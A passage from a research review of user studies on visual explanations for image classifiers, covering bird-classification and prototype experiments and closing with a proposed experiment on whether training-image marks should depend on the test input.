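| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 77.2% | 69.7% |
| Ordinary network, no explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% |

Boxes raised accuracy on birds by 3.5 to 4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. They made no significant difference on everyday objects and animals, probably because most people can already tell these apart.

The gain on birds came from catching more mistakes. People who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected 53 per cent of its wrong labels, while people who judged the ordinary network's labels without an explanation rejected 41 per cent of the wrong ones. But the group with boxes also accepted fewer of the correct labels, 86 per cent compared with 90 per cent. The two groups judged different classifiers, so the boxes may not account for the whole difference.

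Whether CHM-Corr's boxes help overall depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The study used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, but the bird classifiers are right about 85 per cent of the time. If participants behaved the same way at that rate, they would answer correctly 81.1 per cent of the time with the boxes and 82.6 per cent without an explanation. The boxes would improve accuracy only if the classifier were wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time.

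A follow-up, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), let people choose which patches of the test image CHM-Corr should match, and updated the training images, boxes and prediction accordingly. This did not always improve accuracy over the static explanation. Both versions matched against the test image, so comparing them shows the effect of user control, not of dependence on the test input.

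### Marks that depend on a second image

Some teaching experiments are more relevant to the question of test dependence. They use a network's explanations to teach people to tell two bird species apart, and the parts marked on one bird depend to varying degrees on the other bird.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) presents a method that takes an image of each of two species and marks the pair of regions whose exchange would most change the network's prediction. The researchers measured how much the region marked on one image depended on the other image. The marked region agreed with the original 78 per cent of the time when they replaced the second image with another of the same class, but only 42 per cent of the time when they changed its class. The marked region therefore depended somewhat on the particular second image, but much more on its class.

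In one study, 26 graduate students were taught with three kinds of feedback on their mistakes. They later classified 78.8 per cent of birds correctly after seeing the paired marks, 74.3 per cent after seeing Grad-CAM maps and 71.1 per cent after learning only that their answer was wrong. The paired marks depend on the second image, while a Grad-CAM map for a given class does not, so the results compare dependent marks with fixed ones. However, the difference was significant only at a confidence level of 51 per cent, which is hardly any evidence. The paired feedback also contrasted the two species, which could help students even if the marks did not depend on the second image.

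*SCOUT* (2020) marks the regions that are typical of one class and not the other, so the marks depend on the second image's class but on nothing else about that image. After studying ten pairs of bird images with everything outside the marked regions darkened, people classified 95 per cent of new photographs correctly. The figure was 77 per cent when the whole images were lit and 60 per cent when random regions were lit, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The position of the marks clearly mattered, but the experiment covered only two species.

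*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) then compared both methods with a new one on the same image pairs, with 25 participants and 155 pairs of species. The new method also chooses regions for each pair of images, but favours regions that show the same body part.

| Method | Dependence on the second image | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | Class only | 77.4% |
| Counterfactual Visual Explanations | Individual image | 76.7% |
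| Making Heads or Tails | Individual image, same body part preferred | 80.5% |

The second method did slightly worse than the first even though its explanations depend on the individual image, so that dependence was not enough to help people. Matching the same body parts, such as beak with beak, seems to matter more. The new method's lead grew to about 18 points on some pairs, but those pairs were chosen because it matched body parts better on them, which favoured it.

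All of these participants were learning about birds rather than about the network, and the second image was not chosen for its influence on a prediction, so the results apply to training maps only by analogy.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies are mostly about concepts or prototypes, which are patterns a model has learned, illustrated by a few marked images. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people saw a prototype and guessed where the model would find it in another image. They were right 69 per cent of the time with the new method, and 60 and 52 per cent with two older ones. This is a good test of whether people can apply an example to a new image, but it compares different prototypes rather than different marks on one training image.

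In *FaCT* (2025), 38 people judged whether sets of ten images showed an understandable concept. Some people saw a given set with marks that explained the concept, and others saw it without them. The marks did not involve a separate test image.

In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), users searched for planted patches among 1,509 boxed parts of training images. Only 27 of the boxes clearly showed a patch. The boxes were the same for every test input, and fixed boxes like these are enough for repairing a model.

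For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed 10 people who work with machine learning and surveyed 31 model developers. Participants generally preferred attribution to groups of training examples over attribution to individual ones, so developers may have little use for a map of a single training example. Participants also wanted explanations that were stable and let them follow their own hunches when debugging.

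### An experiment with matching, swapped and fixed marks

No published study seems to have compared test-dependent marks with fixed marks on the same influential training example. Such an experiment could start from a training photograph of a dog that ranks highly for two test photographs, A and B, both of which the network calls dogs. Everyone would see photograph A, the prediction and the training photograph. Only the marks on the training photograph would differ:

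- the training map for A
- the training map for B
- the ordinary saliency map for the class "dog"
- no marks

The marked areas should be the same size, and photograph A should have no marks, since marks alone could teach people something. Participants should not know which version they have.

A study could show participants the explanation, remove it, and then ask them to predict the network's answer for altered copies of A, such as one with the muzzle covered and one with the legs covered. Participants would also state how confident they are, and researchers would check the predictions by running the network on the same copies. Asking participants whether they trust the network's prediction for A would mainly measure how persuasive the explanation is.

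| Accuracy of people's predictions | Confidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Highest with the map for A | Any | Dependence on the test input helps |
| Equal with all three maps, lower without marks | Any | Marks help, but their dependence doesn't |
| Equal in all four groups | Highest with the map for A | Dependence only makes the explanation more persuasive |

This tests a training map only indirectly, because a map can be right about one training photograph without helping people predict what the network learned from all of them. Asking what would happen if the muzzle were missing from the training photograph would be more direct, but finding the answer requires retraining the network.

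A group that sees deliberately uninformative marks would show whether people simply pay more attention to marked pictures. In experiments with 1,150 participants, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that people were worse at predicting a classifier when given uninformative explanations than when given none. The design could also follow *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which varies how correct a feature attribution is and measures how well people can then predict the model.

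The study would probably have to be large. In the bird experiment by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With that spread, about 63 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 4 points, which is the effect that adding boxes had. Moving the marks to suit the test input may well have a smaller effect, and detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 250 people per group.
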